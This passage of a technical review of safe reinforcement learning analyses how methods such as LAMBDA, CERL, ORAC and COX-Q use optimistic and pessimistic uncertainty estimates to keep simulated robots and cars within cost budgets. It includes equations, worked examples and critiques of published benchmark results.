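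$$\Psi_k=\begin{cases}\lambda_k\Delta+\tfrac{\rho_k}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if }\lambda_k+\rho_k\Delta\ge 0,\\[2pt] -\lambda_k^2/(2\rho_k) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\rho_k\Delta\big]_+ .$$

The slope of the penalty with respect to cost equals $\lambda_{k+1}$, so the policy responds immediately to the current excess. With an ordinary multiplier, the policy would respond only after the excess had built up over several updates. This delay is one cause of the swings between unsafe and overcautious policies.

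In the example, $\Delta=6$. If $\lambda_k=0.5$ and $\rho_k=0.1$, the weight on cost rises to 1.1. With the average estimate of 22.8, $\Delta$ would be $-2.2$ and the weight would fall to 0.28. Pessimism makes cost count about four times as much in this update, for the same policy and data. Because the world model is differentiable, LAMBDA can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the estimates, and it adjusts the policy accordingly.

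The budget limits the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, but the critic discounts later costs. If a robot incurs 0.05 units of cost at each of its 500 decisions, the total is 25, but the discounted total from the start is about 9. The discount factor therefore partly determines whether the agent meets its budget, and As and colleagues advise users to tune it for new tasks.

### How often the largest of five is large enough

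As and colleagues assume that the true model is among the plausible ones. In the best case, the policy's true cost and the five sampled values are independent draws from the same distribution. Each of the six is then equally likely to be the largest, so the maximum of the samples is at least as high as the true cost with probability 5/6. With $N$ samples, this probability is $N/(N+1)$, so reaching 95% requires 19 samples and reaching 99% requires 99.

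This is much weaker than calibration, because the 5/6 figure applies to only one quantity for one policy. The probability that the reward and cost bounds both hold could be as low as 2/3. The calculation also assumes a policy chosen without regard to the samples, whereas LAMBDA adjusts its policy until the largest cost estimate meets the budget. This favours policies whose cost the samples underestimate. Drawing new models for every update reduces the problem, but it cannot correct an error common to the whole posterior.

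SWAG's posterior is also an approximation. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with the right centre but half the correct spread, the largest of five is at least as high as the true value about 71% of the time instead of 83%. That percentage falls further if the centre is also too low. For example, if all the models have learned from data without moving obstacles, they may make the same mistaken prediction, and drawing more samples will not help.

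Each model simulates only one trajectory from each starting point, so chance also affects the estimates. Suppose all five models are exactly right, and a policy has a 2% chance of a single collision in the next 15 steps. In 90% of cases, no model simulates a collision, so the largest simulated cost is 0 and fails as an upper bound on the true expected cost of 0.02. In the other 10%, the largest simulated cost is 1. Its average over many starting points is therefore almost 0.1, nearly five times the true expected cost.

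This inflation comes from aleatoric uncertainty, so it does not disappear as data accumulate. For cost, it acts as a permanent safety margin of unknown size. For reward, it favours policies with variable outcomes, because the best of five results is higher when results vary more. The critics learn from the selected values, so later estimates are inflated too. LAMBDA may therefore stay within a budget because it exaggerates chance events, even where its posterior is too narrow.

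### Six tasks in Safety-Gym

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety-Gym, a set of simulated environments that Ray, Achiam and Amodei published in 2019. Each environment's name combines a robot, a task and a difficulty level. Point is a simple robot that turns and moves forward, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. The robot must reach a series of goals, push a box to a target or press the right buttons, and it incurs cost when it hits other objects. The cost budget was 25 per 1,000-step episode. As and colleagues trained LAMBDA on each task with five random seeds, for one or two million steps, and measured final results over ten evaluation episodes.

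The LAMBDA paper compares its method with three that learn without a world model. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to satisfy the constraint at each policy update, while TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier to the standard algorithms TRPO and PPO. Rewards in the table below are scaled so that PPO trained without a constraint scores 1. The training cost is the published cost per step multiplied by 1,000.

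| Task | LAMBDA, final cost | LAMBDA, training cost per 1,000 steps | LAMBDA, normalised reward | CPO, normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.2 | 34 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| PointGoal2 | 9.1 | 43 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| CarGoal1 | 23.1 | 36 | 1.28 | 1.58 |
| PointPush1 | 21.4 | 17 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| PointButton1 | 21.7 | 38 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 11.4 | 46 | 5.40 | −0.72 |

LAMBDA was the only method whose final cost, averaged over runs, was within the budget of 25 on every task. Individual runs may still have exceeded the budget, especially on CarGoal1.

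LAMBDA's average normalised reward was 1.526, compared with 0.697 for CPO, but DoggoGoal1 accounts for the whole difference. Unconstrained PPO, the baseline for normalisation, earned only about 1.1 on that task, so LAMBDA's reward of 5.9 became a score of 5.4. On the other five tasks, LAMBDA averages 0.75 and CPO 0.98, but CPO exceeded the budget on all six tasks, so its higher reward came from policies that the constraint forbids. TRPO-Lagrangian, the most successful of the more cautious methods, was over budget on three tasks and averages 0.38 on the same five, about half of LAMBDA's score.

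The comparison was uneven in other ways. The other methods used a simulated distance sensor that objects do not block, rather than images, which made their task easier. They may also have had more training. The main text gives one or two million steps for all methods, but a caption to the learning curves gives 10 million for the others, and 100 million on DoggoGoal1.

LAMBDA did not make training safer. Its normalised training cost averaged 0.466, compared with 0.399 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 0.407 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.642 for CPO. On five of the six tasks, its average cost during training exceeded the budget of 25 per 1,000 steps. This is unsurprising, since the agent can begin with data from random actions, and the multiplier may respond only after the cost estimate has passed the budget. LAMBDA may still cause less harm in total because it learns faster, needing five to ten times fewer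 steps according to As and colleagues. A method with a similar cost per step that trains five times as long causes about five times as much harm.

### What the ablations can separate

In one ablation, As and colleagues removed the safety penalty and kept only the optimism about reward. On PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1, this unconstrained agent earned about as much reward as the full version, so the constraint reduced reward only slightly on those tasks.

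Another ablation kept the world model but replaced the trained policy with a planner that simulates action sequences and discards the unsafe ones, and it performed considerably worse. The planner had no critic, so it could not estimate the value of reaching a goal beyond its short horizon. When no goal was in view, the full agent typically turned until it saw one, but the planner failed to find one.

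The test most relevant to optimism and pessimism replaced the two maxima with an average over five sampled models. LAMBDA generally earned more reward and was safer than this version, which failed to solve PointButton1. Because the change removed both optimism and pessimism, the test cannot show whether optimism accounts for the higher reward and pessimism for the greater safety. Testing one agent with pessimistic cost estimates and average reward estimates, and another with optimistic reward estimates and average cost estimates, would have separated the two effects.

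Averaging also removes most of the inflation due to luck. An agent that used average estimates with a budget of 20 instead of 25 might have been as safe as LAMBDA without any measure of epistemic uncertainty. The simpler version could have been at a further disadvantage because As and colleagues also describe averaging the trajectories themselves. If one model predicts that the robot will pass an obstacle on the left and another predicts that it will pass on the right, the average path goes through the obstacle.

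### A goal hidden behind the box

On PointPush1, LAMBDA stayed within the budget but earned almost no reward. The robot has to push a box to a goal, but the box blocks its view of the goal as it pushes. The version without a safety penalty also failed, so pessimism about cost was not the reason. LAMBDA solved the task safely when As and colleagues made the box partly transparent.

The five models could not help because they represent uncertainty about how the environment works, not about where the goal is. Even a perfect model of the dynamics cannot locate a goal that the robot has never seen. Reward optimism based on differences between the models therefore gives the robot no particular reason to look behind the box.

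### CERL: keeping the policy inside the budget

As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, aimed to make a similar agent safe during training. Their algorithm, CERL (cost-efficient reinforcement learning), replaces SWAG with an ensemble. It still uses the largest cost estimate but no longer uses the largest reward estimate, so it is pessimistic about cost without being optimistic about reward.

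CERL also replaces the augmented Lagrangian with a logarithmic barrier. For a reward to be maximised, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;J_r(\pi,\theta)+\eta\,\ln\Big(d-\max_j J_c(\pi,\theta_j)\Big).$$

The barrier gives cost a weight of $\eta$ divided by the unused budget, so the weight rises as the policy approaches the limit. With $\eta=1$, it is 0.1 when 10 units remain, 1 when one unit remains and 10 when 0.1 units remain. The optimiser also takes smaller steps near the limit so that no update carries the policy over it. The objective is undefined for a policy that is already over budget, so the method must start from a safe policy.

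The experiments used three Safety-Gym tasks with extra obstacles, a budget of 25, five seeds and five million training steps. Only CERL stayed within the budget throughout. LAMBDA and CPO each took about 1.5 million steps to get below it. LAMBDA had a slight advantage on the goal-reaching task at the end of training.

As and colleagues believe the new optimiser was crucial to this result, but the experiments do not separate its effect from the ensemble's. CERL's near-equal final performance also suggests that optimism about reward is unnecessary on these tasks. This is consistent with H-UCRL's results on tasks with steadily rising rewards.

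The optimiser's guarantee requires smooth dynamics, a safe initial policy and unbiased estimates of the slope. Yarden As and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to satisfy in practice, so the evidence that CERL is safe is experimental. CERL also lacks an expansion phase, which ActSafe later added.

### Later comparisons and a smaller budget

*ActSafe*, from the same research group, again compared LAMBDA with a newer method, this time ActSafe, on Safety-Gym tasks with images, using ten seeds. All agents first collected data for 200,000 steps without having to be safe. LAMBDA then earned slightly more reward than ActSafe but incurred much higher costs.

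Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, ran the official LAMBDA code with a budget of 2 on five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety-Gym. Their own agent, SafeDreamer, earned a similar reward with 94.3% less cost. It uses a single world model of a later design and no posterior over the weights. They attribute LAMBDA's weakness to its older world model, which handles signals of very different sizes less well and is prone to instability. The comparison shows that an accurate model without posterior sampling can be safer than a less accurate one with it, but the two agents differ in too many other ways for it to show that sampling is useless.

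Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *PIGDreamer*, where they ran LAMBDA three times on each of five tasks, again with a budget of 2. LAMBDA matched the reward of their own agent but exceeded the budget, and on PointButton1 it learned no useful policy. PIGDreamer receives extra information during training, such as the exact positions of hazards, which partly explains why LAMBDA's cost was higher than PIGDreamer's. LAMBDA's failure to meet the budget does not depend on that comparison. The two papers share an author and use nearly the same settings for LAMBDA, so their tests are not fully independent.

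Both teams kept most of LAMBDA's original settings, which As and colleagues had chosen for a budget of 25. Tuning them for the smaller budget of 2 might have helped, but the failures still suggest a problem with the cost bound or the method that enforces it. If the largest of the five estimates had been a true upper bound on cost, and the augmented Lagrangian had kept it at or below 2, the true cost would also have stayed within the budget.

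## ORAC and COX-Q: optimistic exploration without a world model

ORAC and COX-Q are two recent algorithms that learn without a world model. They train critics of future reward and cost directly on recorded experience, whereas LAMBDA estimates uncertainty in a model of the environment and simulates what that uncertainty implies for reward and cost. ORAC and COX-Q each train several critics for the same quantity and use their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. Unlike LAMBDA, both are optimistic about cost as well as reward when they choose where to explore.

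### Disagreement among critics

Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, developed the method on which both algorithms build, for tasks without a safety constraint. Their agent, OAC, trains two reward critics that differ only in their initial weights. The critics should agree where the agent has plenty of data and may differ elsewhere. If their estimates for an action are $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, then

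$$\mu=\frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2},\qquad \sigma=\frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2},\qquad Q^{\text{UB}}=\mu+\beta\sigma.$$

Estimates of 8 and 12 have a mean of 10 and a $\sigma$ of 2, so with $\beta=4$ the upper estimate, $\mu+\beta\sigma$, is 18. The lower estimate is the smaller of the two, 8, which equals $\mu-\sigma$.

Standard algorithms already train their policies on the lower estimate, because a policy trained to maximize estimated value tends to pick actions that the critics overestimate. These errors spread because critics learn partly from their own estimates of the next state. But the lower estimate works poorly for exploration. The policy can settle on an action that only appears to be the best and stop trying the alternatives that would correct the error, a problem Ciosek and colleagues call "pessimistic underexploration".

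OAC therefore uses two policies. The target policy, which the agent will eventually deploy, learns from the lower estimate. The exploration policy only collects data, and it favours actions with a high upper estimate. This division requires off-policy learning, in which an agent improves one policy with data that another policy collected. In each state, the target policy is a normal distribution over actions with mean $\mu_T$ and covariance $\Sigma_T$. The exploration policy has the same covariance but a different mean:

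$$\mu_E=\mu_T+\eta\,\Sigma_T\,g,\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top\Sigma_T\,g}}.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the upper estimate with respect to the action, and $\delta$ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. This limit keeps training stable and makes disastrous actions less likely. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) removes the limit on the grounds that it also ties exploration to a policy trained on conservative estimates.

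In a task with a safety constraint, the exploration policy causes the harm during training. Testing the target policy does not measure that harm.

### Averaging over the worst outcomes

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, July 2025) introduced ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic). ORAC adds optimistic exploration to WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), an earlier algorithm by Yang and colleagues. WCSAC limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the cost, which is the average cost over the worst outcomes, where these make up a chosen fraction of all outcomes.

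GuardedMaze, one of their test environments, shows how a limit on CVaR differs from a limit on expected cost. An agent can reach its goal by a long path, which always costs 4, or by a short path past a guard post, which costs 2 if the guard is absent and 20 if the guard is present. The budget is $d=5$. If the guard is present in 15% of episodes, the short path's expected cost is $0.85\times2+0.15\times20=4.7$, which is within the budget. In the worst 5% of episodes, however, the guard is always present, so the CVaR at that level is 20 and a risk-averse agent has to take the long path.

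CVaR addresses aleatoric risk, despite the words "worst case". After a million trips along the short path, the agent would know the guard's frequency almost exactly. The CVaR would still be 20, while a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost would have fallen almost to 4.7.

CVaR also doesn't protect against missing data. An agent that has taken the short path three times has a 61% chance of never having met the guard. In that case every cost it has observed is 2, so the average of the worst 5% is also 2. An agent that was pessimistic about what it doesn't know would still allow for a guard, because three trips are too few to rule one out.

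Risk aversion alone does not make learning safe either. For small decision processes with risk-averse agents, Ghosh and Moharrami (2025) prove a bound on total violation in *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive Constrained MDP*, but the bound still grows in proportion to $K^{3/4}$ over $K$ episodes.

### ORAC's exploration policy

ORAC trains several cost critics, each estimating the distribution of future cost as a list of quantiles. For each quantile, it takes the average across critics and subtracts $\beta_C$ standard deviations. It then averages the results over the worst quantiles. The result, $Q_c^{\text{LB}}$, is an optimistic estimate of the average cost in the worst outcomes, with a larger reduction where the critics disagree more.

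The exploration policy shifts as in OAC, along the gradient of

$$Q_r^{\text{UB}}-\bar\lambda\,Q_c^{\text{LB}},\qquad \bar\lambda=\max\big(0,\;\lambda+Q_c^{\text{LB}}-d\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier from the target policy's training. ORAC is thus optimistic about both reward and cost, as OptCMDP is, and the two kinds of uncertainty add up to a combined bonus.

Suppose that early in training, two critics estimate the cost of the long path in GuardedMaze as 5 and 9 at every quantile. The mean is 7, above the budget, so a policy trained on it avoids the path and never collects the data that would show the true cost is 4. With $\beta_C=2$, the value McCarthy and colleagues used in this environment, the lower estimate is 3. If $\lambda=1$, the weight on cost, $\bar\lambda$, is then 0, and the exploration policy considers only reward. Using a pessimistic estimate of 11 in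 the same formula would raise the weight to 7.

The same optimism is dangerous on the short path. Critics trained on few encounters with guards already underestimate the path's risk, and ORAC may lower their estimates further. The agent can then learn the true cost only by incurring it.

### ORAC's results

McCarthy and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times in GuardedMaze, for 500,000 steps. With a 15% chance of a guard, ORAC learned to take the long path in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. With a 10% chance, ORAC succeeded in eight runs and WCSAC in three. WCSAC could get stuck without taking either path, and McCarthy and colleagues suspect that it overestimated the cost of the long one. SAC-Lagrangian, a risk-neutral agent, always chose the short path.

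They also report that ORAC was faster at the 15% setting, averaging 230,000 steps compared with WCSAC's 308,000. But these averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Without its four failures, WCSAC's average is about 180,000, so ORAC's advantage at this setting was that it succeeded more often.

In two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the limit of 10 applied to the average cost over the worst half or quarter of episodes. McCarthy and colleagues trained each agent for five million steps with ten seeds and then tested it for 100 episodes per seed.

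| Task | Episodes constrained | WCSAC reward | WCSAC CVaR | ORAC reward | ORAC CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | worst half | 33.8 | 8.7 | 34.2 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1 | worst quarter | 32.1 | 10.6 | 32.8 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | worst half | 14.2 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1 | worst quarter | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

ORAC met the limit in three of the four cases and WCSAC in one. But every difference between the two is smaller than the reported standard deviations, so the table is weak evidence that ORAC is better.

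The remaining environment, CityLearn, simulates a building where the agent must limit electricity use while keeping the temperature comfortable, even during power cuts. Over ten seeds, ORAC averaged a reward of −1,299 and WCSAC averaged −1,418. Both kept the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes just below the limit of 720, at 703 for ORAC and 700 for WCSAC. ORAC also had about 7% fewer temperature violations during power cuts.

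McCarthy and colleagues varied the optimism about cost, $\beta_C$, in an ablation on PointButton1. The trained agent's average cost over the worst half of episodes was 14.3, 9.6 and 10.3 with $\beta_C$ at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They suggest that enough optimism leads the agent to gather useful experience about uncertain costs. But the trend may be noise, because the lowest and highest settings had only four seeds each. Changing the number of cost critics also gave erratic results. ORAC had a lower worst-half cost than WCSAC with two, five or eight critics, but a higher one with three (14.6 compared with 10.8).

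All these costs come from the target policy. McCarthy and colleagues do not report the exploration policy's costs during training, and they state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration.

### COX-Q's direction of exploration

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, March 2026) introduced COX-Q to control the cost incurred during data collection as well. Like ORAC, it shifts the mean action of the target policy, but it chooses the direction and the length of the shift separately.

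If the critics' mean estimate of future cost is within the budget, the agent follows $g_r$, the gradient of the upper reward estimate. (The pseudocode differs from the main text here and still subtracts the weighted cost gradient.) If the mean estimate exceeds the budget, the agent starts from

$$g_{\text{raw}}=g_r-\lambda g_c,$$

where $g_c$ is the gradient of the lower cost estimate. This direction can still raise cost if $\lambda$ is too small or reduce reward if $\lambda$ is too large. Li and colleagues call either case a gradient conflict. COX-Q resolves it by choosing the closest direction that does neither:

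$$g^*=\begin{cases} g_{\text{raw}}-\dfrac{\langle g_{\text{raw}},g_c\rangle}{\langle g_c,g_c\rangle}\,g_c & \text{if } g_{\text{raw}} \text{ raises cost},\\[8pt] g_{\text{raw}}-\dfrac{\langle g_{\text{raw}},g_r\rangle}{\langle g_r,g_r\rangle}\,g_r & \text{if } g_{\text{raw}} \text{ reduces reward},\\[6pt] g_{\text{raw}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The inner product is $\langle u,v\rangle=u^\top\Sigma_T v$, which gives more weight to directions in which the policy varies more. Li and colleagues also give a formula for a direction that both raises cost and reduces reward, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality rules out this case when $\lambda\ge0$.

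Consider a car whose action has two coordinates, acceleration and steering away from an obstacle. Let $\Sigma_T$ be the identity matrix, $g_r=(4,0)$ and $g_c=(2,-2)$. Accelerating raises both reward and cost, while steering away lowers cost and leaves reward unchanged.

| $\lambda$ | $g_{\text{raw}}$ | Reward change per unit of $\eta$ | Cost change per unit of $\eta$ | $g^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
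| 0.5 | (3, 1) | +12 | +4 | (2, 2) |
| 1.5 | (1, 3) | +4 | −4 | (1, 3) |
| 3 | (−2, 6) | −8 | −16 | (0, 6) |

With $\lambda=0.5$, the raw direction would increase a cost that is already over budget. The rule subtracts half of $g_c$, leaving $(2,2)$, along which reward rises by 8 and estimated cost stays level. This is the raw direction for $\lambda=1$, and the rule gives the same result for any multiplier below 1. With $\lambda=3$, the raw direction makes the car both brake and steer. COX-Q removes the braking, so cost still falls by 12 and reward does not change.

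Other methods resolve conflicts between reward and cost in the policy's parameters during training. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, addresses updates that would raise both reward and cost near the cost limit. COX-Q instead works separately in each state, changing the actions the agent takes while it collects data.

### The length of the shift

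To decide how far to move, COX-Q uses the gradient $g_m$ of the mean cost estimate. Let $s=\langle g_m,g^*\rangle$ be the rate at which mean cost changes along the chosen direction. The step length is

$$\eta^*=\begin{cases}\eta & \text{if } s<0,\\ \min\!\big(\eta,\,(d-Q_c^{\text{mean}})/s\big) & \text{if } s>0 \text{ and } Q_c^{\text{mean}}\le d,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the car's mean future cost is 9, the budget is 10, and $g_m$ is also $(2,-2)$. The car is within budget, so the shift follows $g_r=(4,0)$ and $s=8$. With $\delta=0.5$, the full shift would add 1 to the car's acceleration and raise the mean cost to 11. COX-Q halves the shift, so the estimated mean cost rises to exactly 10.

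Above the budget, this cap can cancel much of COX-Q's optimism about cost. Let $\lambda=0.5$, so the direction is $(2,2)$, and let $g_m=(2.5,-2)$. The lower cost estimate does not change in this direction, but the mean rises because the critics disagree more. Here $s=1$ and $\eta^*=0$, so the agent makes no shift. The cap therefore prevents a move into greater uncertainty that the lower estimate alone would have allowed. The agent still samples from the target policy, which may be over budget.

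COX-Q also adjusts the maximum shift during training. It allows larger shifts when recent costs are below the limit and smaller ones when they are above it. (The printed formula would do the reverse, so anyone repeating the work should check the sign in the code.)

The calculation depends on accurate cost estimates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q does not effectively control cost early in training, when its critics have little data.

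### Conservative value learning

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) warn that multiplier-based methods are highly sensitive to errors in estimated cost, because both the policy and the multiplier depend on that estimate. Training favours policies whose cost the critics underestimate, for the same reason that it favours policies whose reward they overestimate.

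COX-Q counters this bias with truncated quantile critics. Five reward critics and five cost critics each predict a list of quantiles. The agent pools the quantiles for each quantity and can discard some of the highest rewards or lowest costs before using the rest as training targets. It trains the target policy on an upper cost estimate. COX-Q thus uses a different cost estimate for each decision:

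| Decision | Reward estimate | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of exploration | upper | lower |
| Length of the shift | not used | mean |
| Training the target policy | mean | upper |

Li and colleagues doubt how well their critics measure epistemic uncertainty. All the critics learn from the same pooled quantiles, so they may give similar estimates even for actions that are rare in the data. The spread between their estimates would then be too small, and both the upper and lower estimates would be too close to the mean. Li and colleagues suggest keeping the critics more diverse, for example by adding a different fixed random function to each one.

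### Robots and navigation

Li and colleagues first tested COX-Q on Safe Velocity, in which four simulated robots earn reward for moving but incur cost when they exceed a speed limit. They compared it with four off-policy methods, including ORAC and Wu and colleagues' algorithm, CAL, and with four on-policy ones, which learn only from data collected by the current policy. Each method had ten seeds. COX-Q earned high returns and had almost no cost in tests, while its training cost stayed near or below the limit. Other methods had higher training costs on at least one robot. (The paper gives the limit as 5 per episode in the main text and 25 in an appendix.)

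In an ablation, adding either ORAC's or COX-Q's exploration to the quantile critics increased the cost incurred during training on Safe Velocity, but with COX-Q's exploration the cost stayed within the budget. All the variants earned higher returns than the other methods, so Li and colleagues attribute the improvement in returns mainly to the critics.

Safe Navigation consists of five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10, again with ten seeds. COX-Q's returns were similar to or higher than those of the other off-policy methods, with the clearest advantage on CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1. Its exploration rule contributed little, since both exploration methods performed about as well as the quantile critics alone on the navigation tasks in the ablation. Gradient conflicts occurred in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% on PointPush1.

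COX-Q also exceeded the limit early in training on these tasks. Costs were rare, and the critics underestimated them at first. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation, rather than the exploration method, is the main obstacle when costs are sparse.

### Autonomous driving

For a task with more frequent conflicts, Li and colleagues used SMARTS, a traffic simulator. The car had to overtake on a highway, turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, or turn left at a T-junction. They trained each method once per scenario, for 512,000 steps, and tested it for 2,000 episodes. They combined ORAC's exploration rule with COX-Q's critics because McCarthy and colleagues had not released their code and because they found the original ORAC unstable in these scenarios.

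The totals below cover all three scenarios. Unsafe events in training are collisions and driving off the road, while the test figures also include traffic violations. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Unsafe events in 6,000 test episodes | Test timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 14,179 | 933 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 5,290 | 330 | 2 |
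| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC with COX-Q's critics | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

COX-Q was the safest method overall in tests, but no method met the cost limit of 0.01 per episode. Since each unsafe event costs 10, the limit allows about six events in 6,000 episodes. Li and colleagues chose this limit to keep the agent over budget during training, so that COX-Q's exploration rule would apply more often. They also stopped adjusting the maximum shift, which would otherwise have fallen to zero.

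Most of ORAC's timeouts occurred during overtaking, where it timed out in 887 of 2,000 episodes. COX-Q never timed out and had almost the same number of collisions, 99 compared with ORAC's 97. This fits the worked example, in which a large multiplier makes the car brake unless the rule removes the braking.

### The case for pessimism while exploring

Neither paper tests optimism about reward together with pessimism about cost during exploration. In ORAC's ablation, the smallest value of $\beta_C$ is 0.5, which is still optimistic. Testing values of 0 and −1 would have shown the effect of average and pessimistic cost estimates while reward remains optimistic. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that ORAC succeeds in GuardedMaze because of its optimism about reward alone.

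GuardedMaze illustrates a danger of pessimism. If an agent overestimates the cost of a safe route and avoids it completely, it never corrects the mistake. WCSAC got stuck even without a separate margin for epistemic uncertainty in its exploration, and adding one would have raised its cost estimate for the long path further. An agent with a known safe policy could still try the path occasionally, as OptPess-LP does, but WCSAC has no such policy.

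The driving results show how harmful optimism about cost can be. With the same type of critics, ORAC's exploration caused more than twice as many unsafe events in training as COX-Q's, and its policies were no safer in tests. Both methods use the lower cost estimate to set the direction of exploration, so this difference reflects COX-Q's conflict rule and its cap on the shift. CAL, which learns conservative cost estimates and has no optimistic exploration, had the fewest unsafe events in training, although its critics also differ from COX-Q's. These comparisons are tentative because there was only one training run per scenario.

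The early violations in Safe Navigation are another reason for pessimism about cost, because a cap based on mean cost fails when the mean is too low. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) address such errors by adding an artificial cost near risky states the agent has already encountered. They report significantly fewer violations with similar reward. COX-Q could instead base its cap on the upper cost estimate, but that would help only where its five critics disagree. If all five missed the same hazard, the upper estimate would also be too low.

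## When optimism and pessimism pull against each other

Uncertainty about a policy makes the reward bonus larger, which attracts the agent to the policy, and makes the cost penalty larger, which deters it. Suppose one number $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty in both the estimated reward $\hat r$ and the estimated cost $\hat c$. The agent adds $\alpha_r\sigma$ to the reward and $\alpha_c\sigma$ to the cost, and a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ combines them:

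$$(\hat r+\alpha_r\sigma)-\lambda(\hat c+\alpha_c\sigma-d)=\hat r-\lambda(\hat c-d)+(\alpha_r-\lambda\alpha_c)\,\sigma.$$

The coefficient on $\sigma$ determines whether the agent explores. With $\alpha_r=1.5$ and $\alpha_c=1$, it is $0.5$ at $\lambda=1$ and $-0.5$ at $\lambda=2$. The agent therefore prefers the less familiar of two policies with the same estimates at $\lambda=1$, and the more familiar one at $\lambda=2$.

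Uncertainty can itself cause this switch. If the agent tries an unfamiliar policy whose pessimistic cost exceeds the budget, the algorithm raises $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ passes 1.5, the agent goes back to familiar policies. Their pessimistic cost is lower, so $\lambda$ falls and the agent starts to explore again.

An algorithm that is optimistic about cost subtracts the uncertainty from the cost estimate. The coefficient is then $\alpha_r+\lambda\alpha_c$, which is positive for every multiplier $\lambda$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses such estimates and lowers the budget to compensate, as OptPess-PrimalDual does.

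### Why small slack needs a large bonus

The known safe policy, with reward $r_0$ and cost $c_0$, limits how large the multiplier needs to be. CMDPs have no duality gap, as Bura and colleagues note, so at the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies equals the best safe reward $r^*$. The known safe policy is one of those policies, so

$$r^*=\max_\pi\big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda^*(J_c(\pi)-d)\big]\;\ge\; r_0+\lambda^*(d-c_0),\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \lambda^*\le\frac{r^*-r_0}{d-c_0}.$$

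Suppose the best safe policy has a reward of 0.8 and uses the whole cost budget of 0.6, while the known safe policy has a reward of 0.2. If the known policy has zero cost, the bound is 1. If its cost is 0.3, the slack falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the bound rises to 2, so a bonus of 1.5 may no longer be enough.

The agent works with estimates, so its own multiplier can differ from $\lambda^*$. Let its estimates for the best policy be correct but uncertain by $\sigma$, and let it mix this policy with the known one until the pessimistic cost equals the budget. The multiplier is then the extra optimistic reward per unit of extra pessimistic cost, and the coefficient becomes

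$$\alpha_r-\lambda\alpha_c=\Big(\alpha_r-\alpha_c\,\frac{r^*-r_0}{d-c_0}\Big)\frac{d-c_0}{d-c_0+\alpha_c\sigma}.$$

The coefficient's sign depends only on whether $\alpha_r/\alpha_c$ exceeds the bound on $\lambda^*$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a bonus of 1.5, the coefficient is about $0.43$ when the slack is 0.6 and about $-0.38$ when it is 0.3. In the three-action bandit, the coefficient is zero at the threshold of 1.5 radii.

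Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove a similar bound for problems with discount factor $\gamma$:

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{2(1+\omega)}{\zeta(1-\gamma)}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the largest slack that any policy achieves, and $\omega$ is the size of a small random change that the algorithm makes to the rewards. The total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The factor of 2 arises because the estimated problem may have only half the true slack. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) extends the bound to several constraints, with $\zeta$ as the slack in the tightest one. In practice $\zeta$ is hard to estimate, but any positive lower bound on it can be used instead. A designer who uses the multiplier bound to set the bonus would then make the bonus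 larger than necessary.

### Hard constraints and soft penalties

Liu and colleagues' formulas for OptPess-LP make the bonus $1+4H/(d-c_0)$ times the cost penalty. In the three-state ring, this ratio is 11, while the bound on $\lambda^*$ is only 1 once rewards are rescaled to at most 1 per step. The agent should therefore strongly favor unfamiliar actions, yet it ran its base policy for long stretches.

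Bura and colleagues blame its pessimism about cost, but during the initial period the agent has only one certified policy to choose, so even a bonus a million times larger would not change its choice. DOPE performed better even though its bonus is smaller relative to its penalty (2.5 times the penalty for transition errors in the ring).

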